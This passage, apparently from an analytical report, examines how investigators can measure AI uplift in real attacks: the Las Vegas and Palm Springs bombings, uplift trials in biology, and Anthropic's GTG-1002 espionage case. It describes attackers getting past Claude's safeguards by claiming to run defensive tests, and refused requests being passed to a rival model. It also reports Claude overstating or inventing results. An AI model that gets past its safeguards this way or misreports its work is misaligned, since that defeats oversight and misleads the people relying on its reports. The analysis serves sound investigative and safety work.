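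The truck contained about 60 pounds of pyrotechnic material as well as the fuel. Officials described the explosion as a deflagration, meaning that the material burned quickly but did less damage than a high explosive would have. They weren't sure what set it off. MPR News reported that it could have been the flash from the gun Livelsberger used on himself, and The Verge added that investigators hadn't ruled out an electrical short. ChatGPT's answers about gunshots might have helped if the gun set off the explosion, but they played no part in the ignition if a short circuit did.

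A Review-Journal reporter then asked ChatGPT the same 22 questions. It answered 21 in depth and refused one about ammunition, citing its usage policies. All 22 responses took less than eight minutes.

The test is good evidence that OpenAI's safeguards allowed nearly all of these answers in January 2025. Livelsberger therefore probably got usable answers too, unless the model or its safeguards had changed in the meantime. But the test gives no estimate of p₀, because the reporter didn't time anyone answering the same questions with a search engine. The Verge also found that the questions still worked in ChatGPT, and noted that most search methods would turn up the same information. The eight minutes don't include the time needed to read and check the answers. The reporter started with a finished list of questions, whereas Livelsberger had to work out what to ask.

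Commentators on the case mostly addressed different questions. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, thought ChatGPT had helped Livelsberger build the device, but he didn't think Livelsberger's questions to ChatGPT could have raised any flags beforehand. Andrew Maynard, who studies technology transitions at Arizona State University, sided with OpenAI and saw nothing in the chats that Livelsberger "couldn't have found elsewhere". He said he would worry if ChatGPT had supplied hard-to-get information about a biological weapon.

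David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University, said people could have asked the same question about public libraries decades ago. He did think ChatGPT was faster, because someone using a search engine has to sort through the results and read the documents. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought ChatGPT should have refused such questions. She said that if OpenAI doesn't want its models to give out dangerous information and they do, that is bad in itself. Her criticism holds even if the attacker could have done just as much without ChatGPT, because it is about whether the safeguards work.

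Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist, worried about accountability when the "accomplices" to a crime are not human or are people whom the technology shields from liability. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called ChatGPT "a tool" and thought worrying about it distracted people from asking why Livelsberger carried out the attack.

On the public evidence, Maynard's reading of the uplift seems closest to the truth. Livelsberger asked his questions several days before the explosion, which left ample time for an evening of ordinary searching. As a Green Beret, he had probably had more training with explosives than most people, and he used materials that the public can buy. If he had a 90 percent chance of causing an explosion like this without ChatGPT, which is a guess, the chance that he needed it was at most 10 percent. There is also no public evidence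 that ChatGPT made the explosion more severe. The estimate could change if investigators found on his devices that he had searched elsewhere first and failed to find a crucial answer.

### An accomplice and a chatbot in Palm Springs

Police said Livelsberger acted alone, so his only known help came from ChatGPT. After a bombing in California four months later, investigators reported that the attacker had help from both a person and an AI.

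Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs on May 17, 2025. The explosion killed him, injured others and destroyed the clinic's building. He believed that people should not be born without their consent. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that Daniel Park, 32, from Washington State, shared Bartkus's views and that the two had met in fringe online forums.

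The main official account, the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, alleges that Park shipped Bartkus about 180 pounds of a chemical used to make explosives and paid for another 90 pounds days before the bombing. He stayed with Bartkus from January 25 to February 8, and the two spent time "running experiments" in a garage where investigators later found bomb-making chemicals. Three days before Park arrived, Bartkus used an AI chat application to research powerful explosions involving the same chemical. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no jury tested these allegations.

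To separate the contributions, investigators can remove each one in turn and ask what Bartkus could still have done. Without Park's shipments, he would have needed another supplier, because a chatbot can't ship chemicals. He would still have had the chemicals and two weeks of experiments with Park if he hadn't used the AI, and Park may have been the next-best source for much of what the AI could tell him. This makes the AI's uplift look small, but the Department of Justice described only what Bartkus researched, not the replies he got. If one of the replies corrected a mistake that would have made the bomb fail, the uplift could be large.

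Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that Park shipped the chemical in January, the same month as the AI research. If the men chose the chemical before Bartkus asked the AI, the answers can't have led them to it, although they could have affected how he used it. An investigator would therefore want the date of Park's first order.

Removing one contribution at a time can also mislead. If Park and the AI could each have taught Bartkus the same thing, he would still have learned it without the AI or without Park's advice, so neither appears necessary. But he would have failed with neither, so an investigator should also try removing them together. If an attack instead needed chemicals that only Park could supply and a fact that only the AI could supply, each was 100 percent necessary. Because the figures for different helpers don't have to add up to 100 percent, it makes little sense to hold an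 AI responsible for, say, 30 percent of an attack.

Sources disagree about who used the AI. Fox News' *Large explosion occurs outside Palm Springs fertility clinic* attributes the chatbot research to Park, while the Department of Justice says the records show that Bartkus did it. The Department's version is closer to the evidence because it summarises the sworn affidavit. If Park had done the research, the chats would be evidence of what he knew as an accomplice, and investigators would need to show that he passed the answers to Bartkus.

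### Does public information mean no uplift?

After both the Las Vegas explosion and the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI pointed out that the information in ChatGPT's answers was publicly available. This argument is good for simple factual questions, such as whether fireworks are legal in Arizona, which a search engine can answer about as well. It is weaker when the AI saves time, puts scattered information together, corrects mistakes or encourages the user.

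Saving time matters most when the attacker has little of it. Livelsberger had days, but three minutes before the shooting in Florida, Phoenix Ikner asked ChatGPT how to ready a shotgun. He might have found a web page instead, but he would have had little chance to compare pages or recover from a wrong one. An AI can also shorten long projects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) found in a laboratory trial that novices with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than novices with only the internet. In another task, the AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the internet-only group's.

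Many public facts are useful only to someone who can find them and put them in order. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices tried to solve difficult biology problems on a computer. Those with access to AI did better on seven of eight sets of problems. On the eighth, the researchers had given everyone the key paper in advance, and the AI group scored 0.53 against 0.58 for the others. The researchers suspect that the AI's advantage disappeared because nobody had to search for the paper. If so, much of the AI's benefit came from helping novices find the right public source. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the AI models refused some requests.

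Unlike a web page, a chatbot can also point out what is wrong with a user's own plan. Zhang and colleagues estimated that access to AI increased major error correction by 37 percentage points, with a plausible range of 6 to 67. Access had no clear effect on how often people did independent research. Only 12 percent of participants considered error detection the most useful kind of help, so users may not notice how much they depend on it. An investigator should look for messages in which the suspect describes a failed attempt or pastes in a draft, and check whether the next attempt worked.

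When the AI gave encouragement rather than information, it doesn't matter whether the facts were public. The next-best source of encouragement is usually other people, such as members of the forum where Bartkus and Park met. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants with AI were more confident in their answers about biology than those without it, though both groups were overconfident. More confidence could make an attacker more willing to go ahead, but the study didn't measure willingness to hurt anyone. Trials of technical skill can't measure that, because the volunteers have no wish to attack anyone.

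Public availability of the information is a reason to think p₀ is higher. Anyone who relies on it should show how a person with the attacker's skills would have found the information and how long that would have taken.

### Trials with and without AI

Researchers can measure average uplift by assigning some volunteers to work with an AI and others to work without it. Most of the large trials concern biological weapons or other weapons that could kill many people, so they give little direct guidance on shootings or home-made bombs.

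Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released with the downloadable model Beam, describes a trial that compared two AI models using twenty novices. The median score was zero in both groups, and Reflection AI concluded that there was no material uplift. The result suggests that most novices couldn't do the task with either model. But a task this difficult can't reveal smaller differences between the models, and the trial didn't compare either one with a search engine.

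In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues reported on 527 non-experts who wrote attack plans for an experiment with an unreleased Amazon model. One group had internet search, another had the model, and a third wrote a plan with search and revised it later with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans.

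Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet the experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in all four fields, from 19 percent of the time in biology to 69 percent in chemistry. A chat log full of expert-level answers therefore does not prove uplift. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores for likely success are the experts' predictions. Amazon added safeguards before release, and in a follow-up test the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

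The February 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues found a much bigger effect. Novices with AI got about 17 percent of the problems right, compared with about 5 percent for those using only the internet. The headline figure of "4.16×" is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio between the two percentages and shouldn't go into the formula for necessity. Using the percentages gives (17 − 5) / 17, or about 71 percent. If the assumptions hold, a correct answer from a novice with AI more likely than not depended on the AI. But only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems, so the result may not apply to novices in general.

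Working in a laboratory was much harder. Hong and colleagues, also reporting in February, randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. They worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to show that AI lowered the completion rate.

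So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. Those with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For someone who succeeded with AI, a ratio of 1.42 implies about a 30 percent chance that the AI was necessary. The top of the range implies 62 percent, and the bottom is consistent with no help at all. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the AI doubled the chance of success.

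This result surprised some people because AI models were already doing well on written tests. OpenAI's model o3 had beaten 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that people can't learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

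But bad advice from the AI also explains part of the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' chats and lab notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials with the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41 percent for people who started it correctly.

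Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might well find more uplift. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Jia, Bostock and Mak also argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that a lack of laboratory experience offers weak protection, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. If they are right, both p₀ and p₁ may be higher than people assume, so their argument alone doesn't show that the uplift is large.

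Earlier trials were smaller or used much older models. In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Gupta and colleagues list the result as an uplift of 2.53 times. That figure compares the quality of the plans, so it doesn't show that Claude more than doubled the risk of an attack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people that found at most a mild and statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4. It also describes an exercise by RAND, a research institute, that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI.

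The review warns against directly comparing estimates from different kinds of study. The large effect in Zhang and colleagues' study and the small one in Hong and colleagues' trial can both be right, because answering a question on a computer is a different task from making something in a laboratory.

### From an average to one attacker

Even a perfect trial would give an average for its participants, and an attacker may be very different from them. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who aren't. The formula gives a 12.5 percent chance that the drug was necessary for a particular death, so the manufacturer appears to have a good defence.

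Outside the trial, patients choose whether to take the drug. Among 1,000 who take it, two die, and among 1,000 who don't, 28 die. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The people who didn't take it already account for all 28 deaths, so both users who died would have lived without it, and the chance that the drug was necessary for their deaths is 100 percent. The trial's average was misleading because terminally ill patients avoided the drug, so the people who chose it were unlike the people in the trial.

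People who choose a chatbot to plan an attack may be unusual too, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Someone who turns to a chatbot after weeks of failed searches probably has a much lower p₀ than the average volunteer. Someone like Ikner, who asked ChatGPT about everything from homework to haircuts, might have managed just as well with a search engine. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial, says nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate real-world effects.

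If a trial's participants, tasks and models resemble those in the case, an investigator can start from its results and then adjust for evidence about the attacker. Relevant training, an accomplice or successful earlier searches suggest a higher p₀. Failed attempts before the person used the AI suggest a lower one, especially if the AI then corrected the mistake that had caused them. These adjustments are rough, so the investigator should estimate p₀ as a range. If p₁ is 60 percent and p₀ is between 20 and 50 percent, the chance that the AI was necessary is between 17 and 67 percent, and the investigator can't say whether the AI was more likely than not to have been necessary.

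A trial designed around the case could narrow the range. For Las Vegas, researchers could recruit soldiers with training similar to Livelsberger's and give them his general aim instead of his 22 questions. Half would use the December 2024 version of ChatGPT, if OpenAI still had it, and half would use a search engine. They would stop at a written plan, and explosives experts would judge whether each plan was workable, without being told which group had written it. If nearly everyone with a search engine produced a workable plan, the case for uplift would be very weak. If few of them did, OpenAI's point about public information would be a weak defence.

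## How is an AI agent's part in a cyberattack measured?

Matthew Livelsberger had to build the device himself, whatever ChatGPT told him. In a cyberattack, an AI agent can carry out many of the steps, so investigators also need to know how much of the work it did and how much people did. This is hard to measure because the AI provider and the victim each hold only part of the evidence.

### What the provider and the victim can each see

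The provider has the attacker's prompts, the model's tool calls and automatically recorded usage data (telemetry), such as the time of each request. It also has any results the attacker's software sent back to the model. These may include data from the victim's network, but only what passed through the conversation. The provider can't see what the attacker did by hand, with an ordinary script or with a competitor's model.

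The victim's security responders can see logins, new files and outgoing data, but not the attacker's prompts to the AI agent. A login looks the same whether a person or a model decided to try the password.

Suppose the provider's log shows that the model issued a login command at 2:14:07, and the victim's server recorded a successful login from the attacker's address two seconds later. This would be good evidence that the model's command gave the attacker access. Investigators could match the other steps of the intrusion to the model's tool calls in the same way. If a step in the victim's logs has no matching tool call, it probably came from a person, a script or another AI.

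A joined record would therefore establish which steps the model took, which of them worked and when people stepped in, but not how much more the attackers achieved than they would have without the model.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the detection to how sustained the attack was. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out how far the operation extended, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful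 intrusions.

The operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. They told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, collected passwords, moved further into the networks and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators approved the move from surveying to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take.

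Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. An investigator who counted successes from Claude's own reports would therefore overcount them. Anthropic doesn't explain how it confirmed the real intrusions. It also used Claude extensively to analyse the investigation's data, which is understandable given the volume but makes outside checks more valuable.

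Anthropic published a shorter blog post under the same title, which at first described thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". At three requests per second, for example, 5,000 requests take almost half an hour rather than seconds. Firstpost, a news site, had reported that Claude could perform thousands of actions per second.

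Anthropic used the speed of the requests as evidence of autonomy. Several requests per second is too fast for a person typing each one, but ordinary software can send prompts that people wrote in advance. The pace shows that much of the process was automatic, but not how much Claude decided for itself. Tool calls that clearly respond to something Claude had just found would be better evidence of that.

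### What is 80 to 90 percent a share of?

Anthropic's best-known claim about the cyber espionage campaign it reported is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. In the full report, this is a share of "tactical" work, while people contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In the blog post, it is a share of the whole campaign. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* points out this mismatch and says it is unclear whether Anthropic meant the same thing by both descriptions. Choosing the targets and building the attack software are part of the campaign, but they may not count as tactical work.

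Anthropic based the 80 to 90 percent figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it didn't publish the calculation. Its report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and using a weakness, and an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours taking data from a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. Claude's share of the time in each example was between about 86 and 99 percent. Most of that range is above 90 percent, so Anthropic either counted something other than time or included other human work.

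An invented attack on one company shows how much the answer depends on what is counted:

| What is counted | AI or its software | People | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the model | 970 | 30 | 97% |
| Actions on the company's network | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Hours of work | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Major decisions | 2 | 8 | 20% |

In this attack, people chose the company, approved each main stage and decided what to steal. The AI chose which weakness to exploit and which computer to try next. Depending on what they count, a provider could correctly report that AI did 90 percent of the attack, and a critic could correctly put it at 20 percent.

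Counts of actions also depend on how the software carries out the attack. Suppose 700 of the AI's 900 actions were login attempts with different passwords. If the AI had written a script to make all 700 attempts, the log might show a single action. The AI's share would then fall from 90 to 67 percent, even though it had done the same thing to the company.

The figure also depends on how much of the attack the provider can see. If the company's logs contained another 500 actions that people had taken without the model, the AI's share would fall to 60 percent. If a competitor's model had taken those actions, AI's total share would rise to 93 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the group's use of Claude.

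Counting decisions requires someone to judge which ones are major. In its blog post, Anthropic estimates that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign. If only those decisions count, Claude's share is zero. But Claude made many smaller choices, such as which stolen passwords to try on which systems, and some probably affected whether an intrusion succeeded.

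An approval may also be a formality. If an operator accepts every recommendation within two minutes, the AI has in practice made the decision. Investigators can test this by counting how often the operators rejected or changed what Claude proposed. That number would be more informative than the 80 to 90 percent figure, but Anthropic hasn't published it. Knowing the longest stretch Claude worked without human input would also be useful.

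Counting the different techniques in an attack doesn't measure autonomy either. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They classified each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because it used an agent to link many techniques into one operation, and the catalogue has no category for that.

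Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum of 100 on their own risk score, which adds ratings of the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They add the ratings so that an account with no known victim still gets attention if, for example, it has built working malware. This is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate first, but the total can't measure the AI's part, because a more dangerous attacker gets a higher score even if the model contributes the same.

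### The critics' case

Many security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, asked why attackers could get so much out of these models when everyone else got flattery, refusals and nonsense. His experience is fairly weak evidence, since GTG-1002 had built software for the attacks and lied to Claude about what it was doing. Anthropic also reported plenty of nonsense from Claude. But Tentler also wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer, and that request is reasonable because nobody outside Anthropic can check its figure of 80 to 90 percent without them.

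Anthropic didn't publish any indicators of compromise for GTG-1002. These are technical traces, such as file hashes or internet addresses, by which others can recognise an intrusion. Other organisations could have used them to search their own systems and perhaps supply the victim's side of the record. But publishing indicators can also warn the attackers or help people identify victims, and Anthropic did share information privately with affected organisations and the authorities. That may have protected the victims, but everyone else had only Anthropic's account to rely on. Published indicators would have helped confirm that the intrusions happened, but they wouldn't have shown how much of the work Claude did.

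Anthropic also expressed high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but it didn't publish its evidence, which may include account data that it can't reveal. The lack of published evidence weakens the attribution, but it has little bearing on the AI's part, because Claude would have done the same share of the work whoever sponsored the attack.

Other critics pointed out that the attackers used ordinary tools. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) notes that the group relied on open-source software that has existed for years and that defenders can easily detect. The researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers weren't "inventing something new". Anthropic agrees about the tools but argues that having an AI run them together was new. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the attacks were unusually powerful,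 but it doesn't count against the claim that Claude did most of the routine work.

Ars Technica also asked what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether the group would have done better with traditional methods. Both questions are about uplift, and Anthropic's report includes no comparison that would answer them. A low success rate might still suit the attackers if each attempt took them only a few minutes of work.

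Bob Rudis of GreyNoise Intelligence, a security firm, accepted that AI speeds up the work of a tiny fraction of attackers and probably lowers their labour costs. He didn't think it changed the threat much, and suggested that hype was good for business. Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it also uses its report to urge defenders to use more AI. But the report is also embarrassing for Anthropic, because it describes attackers getting past Claude's safeguards.

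The claim that GTG-1002 handed most of its routine work to Claude is believable, and more so given the attacks that providers have reported since. The 80 to 90 percent figure is much less reliable, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what it counts.

### What Anthropic published in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. For most of the cyberattacks, Anthropic now lists indicators such as the attackers' internet addresses and domains, which addresses some of the criticism. These indicators come from later attacks, so they don't help verify the claims about GTG-1002.

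One case has a second public account. Anthropic describes a group it calls GTG-20006, which used Claude to spy on Ukrainian and other European targets. Anthropic considers the group consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group. Part of the operation infected people's devices through hotel Wi-Fi, and Microsoft had published its own report on that method in July 2026. Accounts from two companies make this case much more credible than GTG-1002, but they are much weaker evidence than matching individual commands with entries in a victim's logs would be.

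Anthropic also replaced the single percentage with a range of autonomy. At one end, attackers ask Claude for help with code. Further along, Claude carries out operations while a person makes each targeting decision. At the far end, groups of agents attack several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as "separate axes" because a person directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions.

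This is a better description, but it works better for single tasks than for whole groups. People in GTG-20006 made the individual targeting decisions, while scheduled jobs renewed stolen access without anyone's involvement, so the group belongs at two points on the range. Anthropic also still makes some loose claims. It says AI agents did "nearly all of the work" when criminals linked to the ShinyHunters hacking group took login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, but it doesn't explain what it counted.

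Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. Its numbers cover only attacks that used AI. Some breaches took two to three hours, for example, and one political hacker got into at least 14 of 42 targets. To estimate what attackers would have done without AI, Anthropic mostly relies on its judgment that such work used to need a team. That may well be right, but investigators could test it by comparing a group's attacks before and after it started using AI, while allowing for the experience the group gained in the meantime.

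The same hacker ran the campaign for a month using API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and mixed his or her requests in with the owners'. The provider's account records therefore point to an innocent customer. Investigators have to separate the two sets of requests, using details such as times, internet addresses and what each request was about, before they can measure what the AI did for the attacker.

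The influence operations in the report are easier to trace because their output is public. Anthropic found a post from Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matched Claude's text exactly. It also rated how far each campaign spread on an established six-level scale and found that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. It generally acknowledged when it couldn't check a number. For instance, one operator's dashboard recorded millions of views or likes for a Malaysian official's account, but the figures came from the operator's own software.

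In the weapons cases, Anthropic usually had only the conversations with Claude. It inferred that a rocket test in Yemen had failed because the team came back to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. This is good evidence that something went wrong, but weak evidence of how much Claude had contributed to the rocket. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes a case in which Claude blocked the most sensitive requests for dangerous virus research and the researchers' platform passed those requests to a rival model. Anthropic could document the refusals, but normally only the platform or the rival company would have the rival model's answers.

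Anthropic now gives levels of confidence with its attributions. It has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind one influence operation. It has only low confidence that the people who spied on Uyghurs in Syria were contractors for Chinese state security rather than its officers. In a case about anti-torpedo weapons, it couldn't name an organisation. Readers can see where Anthropic is unsure, which they couldn't with GTG-1002, but most of the evidence is still private.

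### OpenAI's and Google's reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) puts more emphasis on what AI did not do. It observes that attackers typically combine AI with older tools and may use different models at different stages. Even a complete log from one provider can therefore leave out most of an operation.

The company's October report applies this to a Russian influence campaign in Latin America (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russians used ChatGPT to help set up a fake research organisation, but much of what the organisation published appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. If OpenAI had listed only what ChatGPT produced, it would have exaggerated ChatGPT's part. Anthropic's reports would be more useful if they separated the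 human work this clearly.

Google is better placed than either company to combine records of an attacker's AI use with evidence from the victim, because it runs the Gemini model and owns Mandiant, a company that responds to break-ins. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on data from Gemini and on Mandiant's work. For a single attack, though, Google would have both kinds of evidence only if the attacker used Gemini and the victim hired Mandiant or used Google's services.

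In its latest threat report, published on November 16, 2026, Google describes attackers moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several agents. It headed its short summary *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*. Like "80 to 90 percent", "autonomous" needs a definition before anyone can compare Google's findings with another company's.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from Google's September report in which attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. A duration is easier to check than a percentage because the victim's logs can show when the attack started and ended. However, the duration doesn't separate the agents' work from the attackers' preparation.

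John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told ITPro that people can now assume all attackers use AI in some way. If he is right, investigators learn little from finding that a particular attacker used AI.

### Traces on the victim's computers

Incident responders get their best evidence of AI use from malware that contacts a model while running. Google reported the first examples in November 2025, including PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, which prompt a model to write malicious code. A Google report from February 2026 describes a later example, HONESTCUE, which requests code through Gemini's API.

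Such malware has to connect to the model and send it prompts, so a captured copy often contains an API key and the prompts, or the address of a server that holds them. The provider may be able to use the key to find the requests and identify other infected computers that used it. This links the evidence from the malware directly to the provider's records. If the attackers stole the key, however, the account will lead investigators to another victim.

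The prompts in the malware file show only what the malware could request from the model. Responders need network records or the model provider's logs to show that the malware sent those prompts and what the model returned. The code the model wrote may exist only in the computer's working memory.

Sometimes the victim has records of the AI's work without knowing it. SecurityBrief reports that Google described an intrusion in which the attacker got into an organisation's cloud account, switched on its AI services and asked for more graphics hardware to run AI models. Investigators could then use the organisation's cloud logs and bills to find out when and how much the attacker used AI, though these records may not include the prompts.

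It is much harder to show that an AI wrote a piece of ordinary malware. Very tidy comments or a reference to something that doesn't exist may suggest that a model wrote the code, but attackers can remove or imitate these signs, and some reports of AI malware have turned out to be wrong. In May 2026, Google reported that it had found a criminal's exploit for a previously unknown flaw and that it "believes" the criminal developed the exploit with AI, according to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*. Google's caution is appropriate, because even if a model wrote every line, investigators normally can't tell from the finished code which model it was or how much a person corrected.

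The pattern of an intrusion can also be a clue. An agent may read an error message and try a suitable alternative within seconds, on one unfamiliar system after another, whereas a simple script works through a fixed list. But a well-written script can adapt too, and a skilled person may have prepared for the errors.

If police seize the attackers' server, they may find the agent's record of what it did. Claude wrote detailed notes on every phase of the GTG-1002 campaign, including the passwords it had collected and the systems it had found. Because Claude sometimes made things up, investigators would have to check each entry against the victims' logs.

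## How do claims of AI involvement turn out wrong or unprovable?

The argument over GTG-1002 was largely about how much of the work Claude did. Some other claims of AI involvement have more basic problems. In some cases, there may have been no attack. In others, nobody checked whether the attackers used AI, or the records that would settle the question are secret.

### PromptLock

On August 25, 2025, the security company ESET found a piece of ransomware on VirusTotal, a Google website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. This program contained written prompts instead of finished attack code. It sent the prompts to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and the model wrote scripts to search the computer, copy files and encrypt them. ESET named the program PromptLock and called it the first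 known AI-powered ransomware (ESET, 2025).

ESET also said it hadn't seen PromptLock used in a real attack and that the malware was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. Some coverage left this out. CyberScoop reported that ESET claimed to have found AI-powered ransomware "in the wild", which normally means attackers are using it. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* said hackers had finally found a practical use for local AI models.

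PromptLock turned out to be the work of researchers at New York University, who had written it for a study called *Ransomware 3.0* (2025). Md Raz, the PhD student who led the study, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing. They hadn't clearly marked it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. The researchers contacted ESET and the press, and ESET updated its post on September 3, a week after its press release. The university's own account, NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, says ESET learned of the program's origin after two days, so it may have taken a few days to publish the correction.

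ESET could tell from the file how PromptLock worked, but not who had written it or why. All it knew about the file's origin was that someone in the United States had uploaded it. ESET had published hashes of seven samples, so the researchers who wrote PromptLock could check whether the files were theirs. A criminal would have had no reason to come forward, and without the researchers' call people might still think criminals wrote PromptLock.

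The correction was also slightly overstated. iTnews wrote that ESET had attributed the files to malicious actors, but ESET had leaned towards a proof of concept from the start. ESET stands by the word "first", which is fair if "ransomware" includes a laboratory program that was never used to extort anyone. *Ransomware 3.0* says the prototype had no means of spreading to other computers. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) lists it as a hazard rather than an incident because it harmed nobody, which seems right.

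### The 80 percent figure

PromptLock did use AI. By contrast, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025), a working paper from a cybersecurity programme at MIT's Sloan School of Management, covered real attacks but gave very little evidence that they involved AI. It claimed that AI drives 80 percent of ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells an AI-based product for measuring cyber risk.

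The paper labelled eight gangs "AI-enabled" and counted all their attacks, 2,272 of 2,811 (80.83 percent), without looking for AI in each one. It doesn't define "AI-enabled", so a gang that had used a chatbot once to translate an email could have had its whole year's attacks counted. The table shows the source the paper cites for each gang. CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.

| Gang | Attacks in 2024 | Source cited for the gang |
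|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | CISA advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of stopping an infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page on one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's report on the gang's alleged use of AI |

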